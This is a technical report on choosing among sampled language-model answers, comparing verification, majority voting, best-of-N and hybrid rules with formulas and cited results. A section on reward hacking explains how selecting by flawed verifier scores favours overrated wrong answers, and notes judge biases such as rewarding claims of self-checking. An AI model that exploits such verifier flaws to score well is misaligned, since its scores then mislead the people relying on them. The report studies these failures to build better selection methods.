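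Some tasks are much easier to check than to solve. Anyone can quickly check a completed Sudoku, but checking a factual answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared nine benchmarks in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and found larger gains from verification on logic puzzles and mathematics than on factual questions. Even on very hard mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that three models were right about more of the steps in their own solutions when checking them than when writing them. A model that approved every step would score the same on checking as on writing, so the models were detecting at least some of their own errors.

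Many verifiers can't answer the question themselves. A reward model only outputs a score, and a test suite only runs programs, so a developer can only use them to select among sampled answers. If a general model can both answer and verify, a developer should measure the accuracy of its direct answers on the development set before building a selector around it.

### Strength or independence

The checker in Agrawal and colleagues' experiment was stronger than the solvers and also came from a different model family, so its success doesn't show which difference mattered. Shu (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*. Shu drew seven samples per problem, marked each right or wrong, and replaced one of the marks with a verifier's right-or-wrong verdict. This can change the majority only when the marks split four to three.

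With gpt-4o-mini as the generator (64% accurate) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the verifier (86%), accuracy on these close votes rose by 24.2 points. When the models swapped roles, it fell by 11.2 points. The difference between the two models was the same both times, so the reversal suggests that the verifier's strength, rather than its independence, explains the effect. Shu also notes that the usual control, an extra sample from the generator, can't isolate the effect of independence, because a different model usually also differs in accuracy.

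A weak verifier does less harm when it votes with its own answer instead of giving a right-or-wrong verdict. With this method, the stronger model still added 15.0 points on close votes, while the loss from the weaker one shrank to 0.9 points, which could be chance. A weak model's wrong answer often matches none of the samples, so it rarely wins, whereas a wrong verdict counts directly against the correct answer.

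Even when two verifiers are equally accurate, it matters whether their errors are independent of the generator's. On programming problems, gpt-4.1-mini was 87% accurate overall as a verifier, about the same as the generator. But it was only 36% accurate on close votes, and using it lowered accuracy there by 24.5 points. That estimate rests on 14 cases from nine problems. Shu took a strong verifier and corrupted its correct verdicts at random until it was only as accurate as the generator. The corrupted verifier still raised accuracy on close votes by 11.5 points, because random errors don't cluster on problems where the generator's answers are already split. A developer should therefore measure a verifier's likelihood ratio on close votes, since the overall figure may be far too optimistic.

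Across 37 models, Lu and colleagues found that verification helped most when the verifier came from a different family than the solver and least when a model checked itself. Verifiers also approved more wrong solutions from models whose solutions resembled their own. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from self-checking. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

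However, their comparison partly mixes the verifier's independence with the solver's strength. They measure gain as the accuracy of approved solutions minus the solver's accuracy, so a strong model has less room for gain when it checks itself than when it checks weaker models. Strong models' errors are also harder for any verifier to catch. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Even if it approved every correct solution, its likelihood ratio would be 3.1 in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

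*Verification Mirage* (2026) provides cleaner evidence because six models judged the same answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which model wrote each one. The models were more lenient towards their own answers, and on average this preference was stronger when the answers were wrong. That difference would be explained by models having the same blind spots when judging as when answering, but not by a general preference for their own style.

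These results suggest that the most important property of a verifier is its strength relative to the generator on problems where the vote is close. Among verifiers that are strong enough, the best choice is the one whose errors overlap least with the generator's.

### Repeated checks and other kinds of evidence

When one verdict is too weak to overrule the vote, more verdicts help only if the verifier's errors vary from one check to the next. Suppose a verifier approves 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so one approval has a likelihood ratio of 3. Three approvals would give a ratio of 27 if its errors were independent between checks, because the ratios multiply, but the ratio stays at 3 if it makes the same errors every time.

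Real verifiers often behave more like the second case. Iyengar (2026) reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers tested were approved by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of several verdicts makes selection less precise whenever it raises approvals of wrong answers by a larger factor than approvals of correct ones. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) suggests running the verifier twice on the generator's errors to measure how often the verifier repeats its mistakes. If it usually does, the money for further runs is better spent on a different model family or another source of evidence.

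More computation doesn't solve this for self-checks either. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026), models chose among 128 of their own answers, and accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below coverage. Repeated scoring averages out random variation but not consistent bias, which accounts for an estimated 91–99% of the remaining ranking error as computation grows.

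Self-checking can improve with a different format or with training. *V1* (2026) had a model compare its own solutions in pairs while it combined them into new ones. On the 2025 AIME, the model reached 93.3% sooner than with the same procedure without the comparisons, while scoring solutions one at a time slowed progress. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained a model to check its own answers and found that adding these checks to the vote consistently improved accuracy.

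A model can also get new evidence without help from another model. Ma and Zhang had each model either reason through a problem eight more times or write eight programs to compute the answer, and overruled the vote when at least six of the eight agreed on a different answer. Extra reasoning almost never changed the vote and raised accuracy by 0.15 points. Running the programs corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and overturned no correct ones. In a separate test, having gpt-oss-20b predict what its programs would print changed no votes, while running the same programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, although the changes came from only five distinct questions.

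## Reward hacking: why scoring can get worse as the pool grows

In the invented pool of eight samples described earlier, best-of-$N$ failed because one wrong answer outscored the three correct ones, which in turn outscored the other four. A smaller pool would often have left out the overrated answer. To calculate how often, sort the $n$ samples from lowest to highest score, and let $q_i$ be 1 if the $i$-th sample is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If a developer draws $k$ of them at random and returns the top scorer, the chance that it is correct is

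$$\text{best-of-}k = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, q_i$$

The fraction is the chance that sample $i$ is among the $k$ and outscores the rest.

| Samples drawn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-$k$ accuracy | 38% | 54% | 55% | 49% | 25% | 0% |
| Coverage | 38% | 64% | 82% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

Coverage never falls as the pool grows, but best-of-$k$ accuracy peaks at three samples and then drops to zero. Reward hacking, also called overoptimization, means selecting answers that score high because of flaws in the verifier rather than their quality.

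### When overrated answers take over

We can treat a score as the answer's true quality plus an error. Picking the highest score favours high-quality answers, but also answers with large positive errors. If quality and error both follow normal distributions with the same spread, the highest-scoring of 100 samples is on average 1.8 standard deviations better than a typical sample, and its score overstates its quality by another 1.8. With 1,000 samples, both figures rise to 2.3, so the chosen answer still improves even though its score is more misleading.

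Larger pools can give worse answers only if the verifier scores some wrong answers above good ones. Suppose 60% of a model's samples are correct. Of the wrong samples, the verifier scores most (39% of all samples) below every correct one and the rest (1%) above every correct one. Best-of-$N$ is then right when the pool has a correct sample and no overrated one, which has probability $0.99^N - 0.39^N$. This is 94% for five samples and 85% for 16, but 53% for 64, which is worse than the 60% from picking at random. Yet the verifier ranks a correct sample above a wrong one 97.5% of the time, so it would do very well in a test on random pairs.

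### The overoptimization curve

The best-known early measurements are by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of answers they needed to score, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people and trained other reward models, the proxies, on its labels. They then selected answers by proxy score and tracked the gold score. For best-of-$N$, the gain in gold score follows a parabola:

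$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far selection has shifted the answers from what the model usually writes. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ vary smoothly with the size of the proxy. For best-of-$N$, *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) quotes the bound $d^2 \le \ln N - (N-1)/N$.

The gain declines slowly because $d$ grows slowly with $N$. If the bound holds exactly and the gain peaks at 100 samples, the gain is still 74% of its peak at 10,000 samples and reaches zero only at about five million. Reinforcement learning, which trains the model to score well, can increase $d$ much further. A developer who only selects from small pools therefore faces less risk of this decline than one who trains on the same reward model, although the 1% example shows that a verifier with a few extreme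 errors can fail with a much smaller pool.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of decline in methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) measured how the peak depends on the amount of training data. It trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and drew 8,192 responses per prompt. The peak gain grew roughly as $a + b\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. On that formula, going from 600 to about 10,000 comparisons raises the peak as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000.

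### The ceiling set by false positives

Some systems draw samples until the verifier accepts one. Every draw has the same odds, so the accepted answer is as accurate as a random pick among the approved solutions in a large pool, however many draws it takes. Let $p$ be the accuracy of a single sample, $t$ the share of correct samples that the verifier accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The formula given earlier for such a pick then becomes

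$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, a model that is right 20% of the time reaches $0.18/0.26 = 69\%$ accuracy. A model that is right 5% of the time reaches only $0.045/0.14 = 32\%$, and more sampling will not raise that. To get the weaker model to 90%, the verifier would have to accept no more than about 0.5% of wrong answers.

A better generator may raise the ceiling less than expected, because Zhou and colleagues and Iyengar both found that strong models' errors are harder to catch. If $p$ rises from 20% to 40% but $f$ rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the ceiling falls from 69% to 67%.

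In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They accepted any program that passed the original tests, then checked it against a much larger set of hidden tests. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. For several models, accepted programs were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of sampling would let those models match it. Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile code. But the formula predicts a lower ceiling for a weaker model even if $f$ is the same as for a stronger one, so the result doesn't require that explanation.

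They also scored each returned program 1 if it was correct and deducted a penalty if it was wrong. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models shown, even with no deduction for extra attempts. Each attempt at a given task has the same odds, but most easy tasks are finished after an attempt or two. Later attempts therefore go mainly to hard tasks, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

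Their simplified model of Llama-3.1-8B writes a correct program 87% of the time on 58% of tasks and 13% of the time on the rest. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program accepted on the first attempt is then correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% on the second and 42% on the third. If the penalty for a wrong program equals the reward for a correct one, the system should stop after two attempts. Without a penalty, extra attempts never reduce the expected number of correct programs, because the system keeps the first program it accepts.

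These results are for 2024 models on easy tasks, and weak tests in nearly half the HumanEval tasks caused most of the effect. The formula applies to any verifier with false positives. A proof checker that accepts only valid proofs has $f = 0$, so it has no such ceiling.

### Easy questions, hard questions and rare answers

In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied when reward models help and when they hurt. With ten samples per problem on MATH-500, best-of-$N$ usually beat voting by less than five points, and for Qwen2.5-3B it lost to voting whichever of the four reward models it used. They also sorted the problems by how many of ten samples Qwen2.5-3B got right, from level 1 (nine or ten) to level 5 (none or one), and compared selection rules on pools of 128 samples.

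| Level | Problems | Majority vote | Best-of-128, outcome model | Best-of-128, process model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (easiest) | 163 | 98.8% | 99.4% | 88.3% |
| 2 | 83 | 98.8% | 92.8% | 71.1% |
| 3 | 56 | 80.4% | 69.6% | 78.6% |
| 4 | 65 | 49.2% | 58.5% | 53.8% |
| 5 (hardest) | 133 | 5.3% | 17.3% | 21.8% |
| All | 500 | 65.4% | 67.8% | 62.2% |

Voting was better on most of the easier levels, and scoring was better on the hardest two. Some of this follows from how the problems were sorted into levels. When nearly all samples are correct, the vote is almost always right and another rule can hardly do better, while another rule can hardly do worse when nearly all are wrong. Even a random pick would lose to voting at level 1 and might beat it at level 5. The process model's 88.3% at level 1 is more telling, because a random pick there would be right about 90% of the time. On the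 easiest problems, using its scores to choose from a large pool was no better than choosing at random.

Li and colleagues also sorted the problems by MATH's own difficulty ratings, which don't depend on the model, and found a similar pattern. On the easiest problems, voting scored 93% and the process model 79%. On the hardest, voting scored 37% and the process model 46%. The pattern was weaker on other benchmarks. On GSM8K, the process model lost only about five of 356 level-1 problems and beat voting overall by 4.6 points. On OlympiadBench, neither reward model lost any level-1 problems. The same trade-off appeared when the reward model chose among solutions found by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds solutions step by step and explores the promising branches further.

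To explain why scoring can get worse in larger pools, Li and colleagues looked at the highest-scoring wrong answer to each question. It usually appeared fewer than five times in the pool, and common wrong answers rarely had the top score. They suggest that reward models train on a narrow range of solutions and score unusual ones inaccurately, and larger pools are more likely to contain unusual solutions. The evidence for this explanation is incomplete, because if most wrong samples have rare answers, the top-scoring wrong sample would usually have one even if the scores were random. Whatever the cause, a high-scoring answer with few votes deserves suspicion.

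Best-of-$N$ got steadily worse as the temperature rose for both generators tested, while voting and coverage declined only above about 0.9. Wrong answers also became more varied, which fits the idea that the reward model scores unusual mistakes too highly.

The evidence that accuracy falls with pool size is weaker. In one comparison, best-of-$N$ with the outcome model scored 67% with 32 samples and 63% with 128. But the table above shows the same models scoring 67.8% with 128 samples, so the two results for 128 samples differ by as much as the apparent decline. It is safer to conclude that accuracy stops improving after about 30 samples, while coverage keeps rising.

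Li and colleagues' method, CRISP, uses a kind of weighted vote that adds up the scores of samples with the same answer. If the first samples all agree, it accepts their answer immediately. Otherwise, it generates more solutions from the opening steps of high-scoring ones. Over five runs on MATH with the process model, CRISP averaged 76.8%, compared with 65.2% for best-of-$N$. In a separate test, removing the shared-answer scoring lowered accuracy from 78% to 75%, and removing the reused openings lowered it to 72%. Much of the gain therefore came from generating better solutions, which selection alone cannot do.

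### Is best-of-N the best rule?

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-$N$ can be suboptimal even with the ideal pool size. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that it is optimal when well tuned. The theorems are compatible because they use different measures of performance.

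Both papers compare the selected answers with those of some better model $\pi^*$, and call the shortfall regret. Huang and colleagues measure success by the average true reward and the verifier's error $\varepsilon$ by the root-mean-square difference between its scores and the true rewards. They define $C$ as the average, over answers from $\pi^*$, of how many times likelier $\pi^*$ is to give an answer than the original model. If $\pi^*$ is the original model with its wrong answers removed, and the original is right with probability $p$, then $C = 1/p$. For rewards between 0 and 1, leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that

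$$\text{regret of best-of-}N \lesssim \frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

The first term shrinks as the pool becomes more likely to contain a good answer, and the second grows as the pool contains more verifier errors. The paper also constructs problems on which the regret does grow as $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$, and shows that for any $N$ there is a problem with regret of about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. The best possible rule achieves about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and a small $C$, the regret is around 0.01 for best-of-$N$ and 0.001 for the best possible rule.

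InferenceTimePessimism, an alternative to Best-of-$N$, reaches the ideal rate. It weights each sample by how far its score exceeds a threshold and uses those weights as return probabilities. Best-of-$N$ can make an answer up to $N$ times as likely as it was under the original model, so a rare overrated answer can become the likely choice in a large pool. The pessimistic rule caps that multiple regardless of pool size, so its guarantee does not weaken as $N$ grows.

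Sriraman and Block instead measure success by the win rate, the share of comparisons with a random answer from the original model that the selected answer wins. Their measure of verifier error, $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, is the share of random pairs that the verifier ranks differently from the true reward, with ties counting half. They argue that this is closer to how people train and test reward models, and that it correctly ignores changes of scale, since doubling every score doesn't affect which one is highest. Again leaving out logarithms,

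$$\text{regret of best-of-}N \lesssim N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \mathcal{E}_N$$

The term $\mathcal{E}_N$ is the excess probability that $\pi^*$ gives to answers that are more than $N$ times as likely under $\pi^*$ as under the original model. If the original model is right 5% of the time and $\pi^*$ only removes its wrong answers, this term is zero with 20 or more samples. Sriraman and Block prove that no rule can guarantee a trade-off between the two terms that is better by more than a logarithmic factor.

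| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure of success | Average true reward | Win rate |
| Measure of verifier error | Squared error of the scores | Pairs ranked differently |
| Best-of-$N$ with the best $N$ | Suboptimal on some problems | Optimal up to a logarithm |
| Best-of-$N$ with very large $N$ | Gets worse on some problems | Guarantee weakens |
| Proposed rule | Weights above a threshold | Random pick from the top fraction |

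The results differ because missing very rare, very valuable answers can greatly reduce the average reward but barely affects the win rate. For tasks with only right and wrong answers, the two measures are equivalent, and well-tuned best-of-$N$ is close to optimal in both papers. On open-ended tasks, the choice of measure depends on whether the size of a quality difference matters. Win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one as the same loss, so it is a poor guide where rare disasters would do serious harm.

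In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice between these rules. They drew 8,192 samples from Phi-3-Mini for each GSM8K problem. With the weakest reward model, best-of-$N$ was 5.6% less accurate than a single sample, while the pessimistic rule was 0.9% more accurate. With the two largest reward models, best-of-$N$ was 12.1% and 13.1% more accurate than a single sample, slightly ahead of the pessimistic rule. They tuned the pessimistic rule but left best-of-$N$ at 8,192 samples, which favours their method.

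### Biases of judges

A judge's biases do more harm in a large pool if they depend on a feature of the answer. Suppose a judge gives top marks to any solution that ends with a statement that it has been checked, and 1% of a model's solutions are wrong and end that way. A pool of eight has an 8% chance of containing at least one such solution, and a pool of 128 has a 72% chance. A preference for long answers also does more harm in a large pool, because the longest answer there is usually longer than the longest in a small pool.

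Correcting for length may not be enough. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, adding a length correction to training did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. The experiment trained models on preferences and did not test judges, so it is only indirect evidence about choosing among sampled answers.

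Position bias is different because an answer's place in the list doesn't depend on its content, so drawing more samples doesn't produce answers that exploit it. Averaging over several random orders reduces it. A judge's preference for its own model's writing also matters less when one model wrote the whole pool, because every candidate gets the bonus. The preference still does harm if the bonus is larger for wrong answers, as *Verification Mirage* found in the medical imaging study described earlier.

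### Warning signs and remedies

The clearest warning sign is a rising score without rising accuracy. In Huang and colleagues' GSM8K test with the weakest reward model, the selected answers' scores kept rising with $N$ while their accuracy fell. Detecting this requires labelled problems, because the scores alone look like progress. Counting how often a larger pool changes a correct choice into a wrong one also helps. Li and colleagues found that these changes became more common as the pool grew, and more so with reward models than with voting.

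To choose a cap on pool size, a developer can score one large pool of answers per development problem and use the best-of-$k$ formula above to estimate accuracy at every smaller size, without generating more answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses this kind of estimate for its curves. This method finds the size that works best on average across problems, but Huang and colleagues point out that the safe size for a particular prompt may be impossible to know.

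**Softened selection.** Instead of always returning the top scorer, a system can choose at random in a way that favours high scores. Soft best-of-$N$, which Aminian and colleagues analyse, returns sample $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta r_j}}$$

A very large $\beta$ gives best-of-$N$, and $\beta = 0$ gives a random pick. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from the original model is at most $\beta$ however large the pool is, whereas for best-of-$N$ it can keep growing with $\ln N$. The table shows how often each rule would return each of four samples with different scores. The pessimistic rule has a separate parameter, also called $\beta$, but larger values of it make the rule more cautious.

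| Rule | Score 0.90 | Score 0.80 | Score 0.60 | Score 0.30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-$N$ | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft best-of-$N$, $\beta = 10$ | 70% | 26% | 4% | under 1% |
| Pessimistic rule, $\beta = 0.2$ | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Random pick from the top half | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The simplest of these rules is Sriraman and Block's, which picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of the pool. In the earlier example with 1% overrated answers, the top fifth of a very large pool consists of that 1% and another 19% that are correct. A random pick from that fifth is right 95% of the time, while best-of-$N$ on the same pool is almost always wrong. All these rules lose some accuracy when the verifier is good, because they sometimes pass over a correct top-scoring answer. Aminian and colleagues found that softening helps most when the reward model is poor.

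Requiring two verifiers to accept an answer raises the ceiling if they make different mistakes. If each has $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$ and their errors are independent, the ceiling for the model that is right 5% of the time rises from 32% to 81%. Taking the majority of several verdicts can make a wrong answer more likely to be approved. If each judge has a 60% chance of approving a particular wrong answer, a majority of nine judges approves it 73% of the time.

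**Held-out checks.** Tests of a selection rule should use evidence that the rule did not use. Stroebl and colleagues would have missed the false positives if they had measured accuracy with the same tests that accepted the programs. A reward model's scores would likewise miss errors in the answers it selects, because those answers were selected for their high scores. Iyengar recommends remeasuring a verifier's error rates whenever the generator changes, since a new model may make mistakes that the old measurements did not cover.

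## Combining votes with scores

Hybrid rules use both the votes and the scores. On the invented pool of eight samples from the start of this report, voting returns A and best-of-$N$ returns C, but four hybrid rules from the literature all return the correct answer, B.

### Four rules on one pool

The simplest hybrid is the score-weighted vote, which adds up the scores for each answer and returns the highest total:

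$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} r_i$$

A's four low scores add up to 1.30, B's three scores to 2.10 and C's single score to 0.90.

These totals depend on where the verifier's scale starts. Adding 1 to every score doesn't change the order of the samples, but it makes the totals 5.30, 5.10 and 1.90, so A wins. If scores can be negative, an extra vote can lower an answer's total. That might explain why the weighted vote did so badly when Rakhsha and colleagues tested it on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. With 128 samples from Qwen2.5-3B and the reward model GRM, it scored 54.9%, compared with 76.2% for voting and 77.7% for best-of-$N$.

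Pessimistic verification uses each answer's average score $\bar{r}_a$, so shifting the scale has no effect. It then subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the number of votes $n_a$ grows:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \left( \bar{r}_a - \alpha\,\frac{\ln N}{n_a + 1} \right)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the penalties are 0.21 for A, 0.26 for B and 0.52 for C. Shi and Jin (2025) introduced the rule in *Heimdall*, named after their generative verifier. They treat each distinct answer as a slot machine and each verification as one play. An average over few plays is unreliable, so the rule subtracts a larger penalty from it. In their version, the verifier checks every solution $M$ times, and the penalty is $\alpha \ln(NM)/(n_a M + 1)$. The denominator is the same for 16 checks of one solution as for one check each of 16 solutions, which makes the penalty too small if the verifier repeats its mistakes when it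 rechecks a solution.

Best-of-Majority, from Di, Ji and colleagues (2026), drops every answer whose share of the pool is below a threshold, then returns the remaining answer with the highest score. If the threshold requires two votes, the method drops C. In their experiments, an answer's score is the average score of its samples, so B beats A, 0.70 to 0.33.

Majority-of-the-Bests, the method of Rakhsha and colleagues, draws many small subsets of $m$ samples from the pool, with replacement. It finds the top scorer in each subset and returns the answer that wins most often. No simulation is necessary. With the samples sorted from lowest to highest score, sample $k$ wins a subset with probability

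$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^m - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^m$$

For subsets of four, C wins whenever its sample is in the subset, which happens with probability $1 - (7/8)^4 = 41\%$. B wins when the subset has at least one B sample and no C sample, which happens with probability $(7/8)^4 - (4/8)^4 = 52\%$.

| Rule | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score-weighted vote | 1.30 | **2.10** | 0.90 |
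| Pessimistic verification, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.12 | **0.44** | 0.38 |
| Best-of-Majority, at least two votes | 0.33 | **0.70** | dropped |
| Majority-of-the-Bests, subsets of four | 6% | **52%** | 41% |

### If C were correct

The pool does not prove that B is right. If C were correct, best-of-$N$ would have selected it and all four hybrids would have rejected it. Each hybrid has a setting that moves it between voting and best-of-$N$, and with other settings it would have returned A or C. In the first row below, the weighted vote subtracts a constant $b$ from every score before adding the scores.

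| Setting | Returns A | Returns B | Returns C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant $b$ in the weighted vote | below −0.8 | −0.8 to 0.6 | above 0.6 |
| Penalty $\alpha$ in pessimistic verification | above 3.6 | 0.38 to 3.6 | below 0.38 |
| Votes that Best-of-Majority requires | 4 | 2 or 3 | 1 |
| Subset size in Majority-of-the-Bests | 1 | 2 to 4 | 5 or more |

The right value of $\alpha$ depends on how reliable the verifier is. Montgomery and colleagues found that $\alpha = 0.5$ worked best for their small reward model on 147 validation problems. Shi and Jin used $\alpha = 0.1$ with their much stronger verifier. In this example, that value would select C.

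Hybrids mainly lose correct answers that are rare among the samples. Suppose 2% of a model's samples are correct and the verifier is perfect. Best-of-128 then succeeds 92% of the time. If Majority-of-the-Bests uses subsets of 11, only about 20% of the subsets contain a correct sample, so a common wrong answer can easily win more of them. Most hybrids would fail on the trigonometry problem for which Lightman and colleagues' process model found one of roughly two correct solutions among 1,860.

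### The best weight for each vote

The settings above are rules of thumb, but *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives how much weight each vote should get under a simple model of the generator and the verifier. In this model, $K$ candidate answers are equally likely in advance to be correct. The generator gives the correct answer with probability $q$ and each of the others with probability $(1-q)/(K-1)$. The verifier's scores follow the distribution $f_1$ for correct samples and $f_0$ for wrong ones.

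If $a$ is the true answer, every sample that gives $a$ is correct and every other sample is wrong. The probability of seeing this pool and these scores is then

$$\prod_{i:\,a_i = a} q\,f_1(r_i) \;\times \prod_{i:\,a_i \neq a} \frac{1-q}{K-1}\,f_0(r_i)$$

To compare candidates, divide this by what the product would be if every sample were wrong. That number is the same for every candidate, so dividing by it doesn't change which one is most likely. The samples that don't give $a$ cancel out, and taking logarithms turns the remaining product into a sum. The most likely answer is the one whose votes have the largest total weight, where each vote has the weight

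$$w_i = \ln\frac{f_1(r_i)}{f_0(r_i)} + \ln\frac{q\,(K-1)}{1-q}$$

The first term is the log-likelihood ratio of the score, which also determines when a single verdict should overrule the vote. The second measures the generator's reliability and is positive when the generator beats a random guess among the $K$ answers. If the scores carry no information, the first term is zero and all votes count equally, so majority voting is optimal as long as $q > 1/K$. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves a similar result for combining different models. Majority voting is optimal if the models are equally accurate, and with two possible answers each model's weight should be proportional to the log-odds of its accuracy.

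For the example pool, suppose $f_1(r)/f_0(r) = r/(1-r)$. A score of 0.9 then favours correctness by nine to one, and a score of 0.5 is neutral. Adding the first terms gives −2.97 for A, 2.64 for B and 2.20 for C. With three candidates and $q = 0.5$, the reliability term adds 0.69 per vote, and B wins by 4.72 to 2.89. With $q = 0.2$, it subtracts 0.69 per vote, and C wins by 1.50 to 0.56. The winner changes at $q = 0.29$. So the same votes and scores can favour the common answer on an easy question and the rare one on a hard question.

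### Why low scores should count against an answer

With $q = 0.5$, A's four votes have a total weight of −0.20, which makes A slightly less likely than an answer with no votes. In an ordinary weighted vote, votes can't count against an answer if all scores are positive. Seven samples that each scored 0.325, A's average, would total 2.28 and beat B, even though the verifier rates each one as probably wrong.

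Kuang and colleagues plotted the optimal weights for six pairs of generator and verifier, and low scores had negative weights in all six. The score at which the weight changed sign varied from pair to pair. The first term must be negative for some scores, because $f_1$ and $f_0$ both have a total probability of 1, so $f_1$ can't exceed $f_0$ everywhere. The sign of the whole weight also depends on the reliability term.

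They also fitted a weight of the form $r - b$ and found that accuracy was highest with $b$ above zero for every generator, although the search allowed values down to −1. This supports negative weights. Their other fitted form, $\ln\frac{r}{1-r} - \ln\frac{b}{1-b}$, led to the same conclusion, but that result isn't evidence for negative weights because the formula gives some low scores a negative weight for any $b$ between 0 and 1.

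In the formula, the optimal rule gives negative weights to samples that its verifier rates poorly, so it follows the verifier. Shu wrongly describes these weights as a sign that the rule votes against the verifier.

### Where the independence assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that, given the true answer, the samples are independent and each score depends only on its own sample. It also assumes that the generator spreads its errors evenly over the wrong answers.

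A model draws its samples for one prompt independently, but $q$ and the model's most common wrong answer vary from question to question and are unknown for a new one. Suppose there are ten candidate answers, and the model gives the correct one 40% of the time and one particular wrong one 50% of the time. The formula assumes that each wrong answer gets only 6.7% of the samples, so it treats a 50% share as overwhelming evidence for the wrong answer.

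Shu found that extra votes can add little when problems vary in difficulty. On hard MATH-500 problems, single samples from gpt-4o-mini were right 64.1% of the time, and the majority of 17 samples was right 63.9% of the time. If every sample on every problem had the same 64.1% chance of being right, the majority of 17 would be right about 89% of the time.

The formula also adds up the scores' log-likelihood ratios as if each score were independent evidence, but as with repeated verdicts, high scores for ten copies of the same mistake provide little more evidence than one. In Shu's programming experiment, where the verifier's accuracy fell sharply on close votes, the verifier's errors correlated more strongly with those of individual samples (0.53) than the samples' errors did with each other (0.46).

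Kuang and colleagues measured how much these problems hurt performance. For most verifiers, their estimate of $q$ on a new question was off by more than 0.2 on average, enough to switch the winning answer in the example pool between B and C. With Qwen's 7-billion-parameter process model, a vote that estimated both terms from labelled problems scored 58.5%. Replacing the estimated $q$ with its true value for each question raised the score to 62.4%, and using the true values of both terms raised it to 65.8%. No deployed system could reach 65.8%, because that requires knowing which samples are correct.

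They also replaced the verifier with artificial scores drawn from the same two distributions on every question. The estimated formula then beat the best of the simpler fitted rules, 57.1% to 55.8%, whereas the simpler rules usually won with real verifiers. The theory therefore seems sound, and the practical obstacle is that real scores mean different things on different questions.

### Learning the weights from labelled problems

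Calibration fits the weights to a particular generator and verifier. A developer samples answers to problems with known solutions, scores every sample and marks it right or wrong. Kuang and colleagues tried three ways of turning these records into weights. The most direct one fits one smooth curve to the scores of correct samples and another to the scores of wrong samples, then uses them to calculate $f_1/f_0$. It estimates $q$ for a new question by converting each sample's score into a probability of being correct and averaging these probabilities. The other two use the formulas with the single constant $b$. They try many values of $b$ and keep the one that gets the most labelled problems right. Samples that score below $b$ then count against their answer.

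They tested all 35 pairings of five generators with seven process reward models. On the 7,500 training problems of MATH, they drew 32 samples per problem, calibrated on 1,000 problems and tested on another 5,500. On MATH-500, they drew 112 samples per problem, calibrated on 100 problems and tested on 300. The table shows MATH results for five of the reward models, averaged over the five generators. The last column uses the logarithmic formula with $b$.

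| Verifier | Voting | Best-of-$N$ | Weighted vote | Calibrated vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 57.1% | 52.7% | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 57.1% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 63.3% |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 57.1% | 58.3% | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama3.1-DS-8B | 57.1% | 58.9% | 59.7% | 61.5% |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 59.2% | 65.3% | 63.5% | 65.9% |

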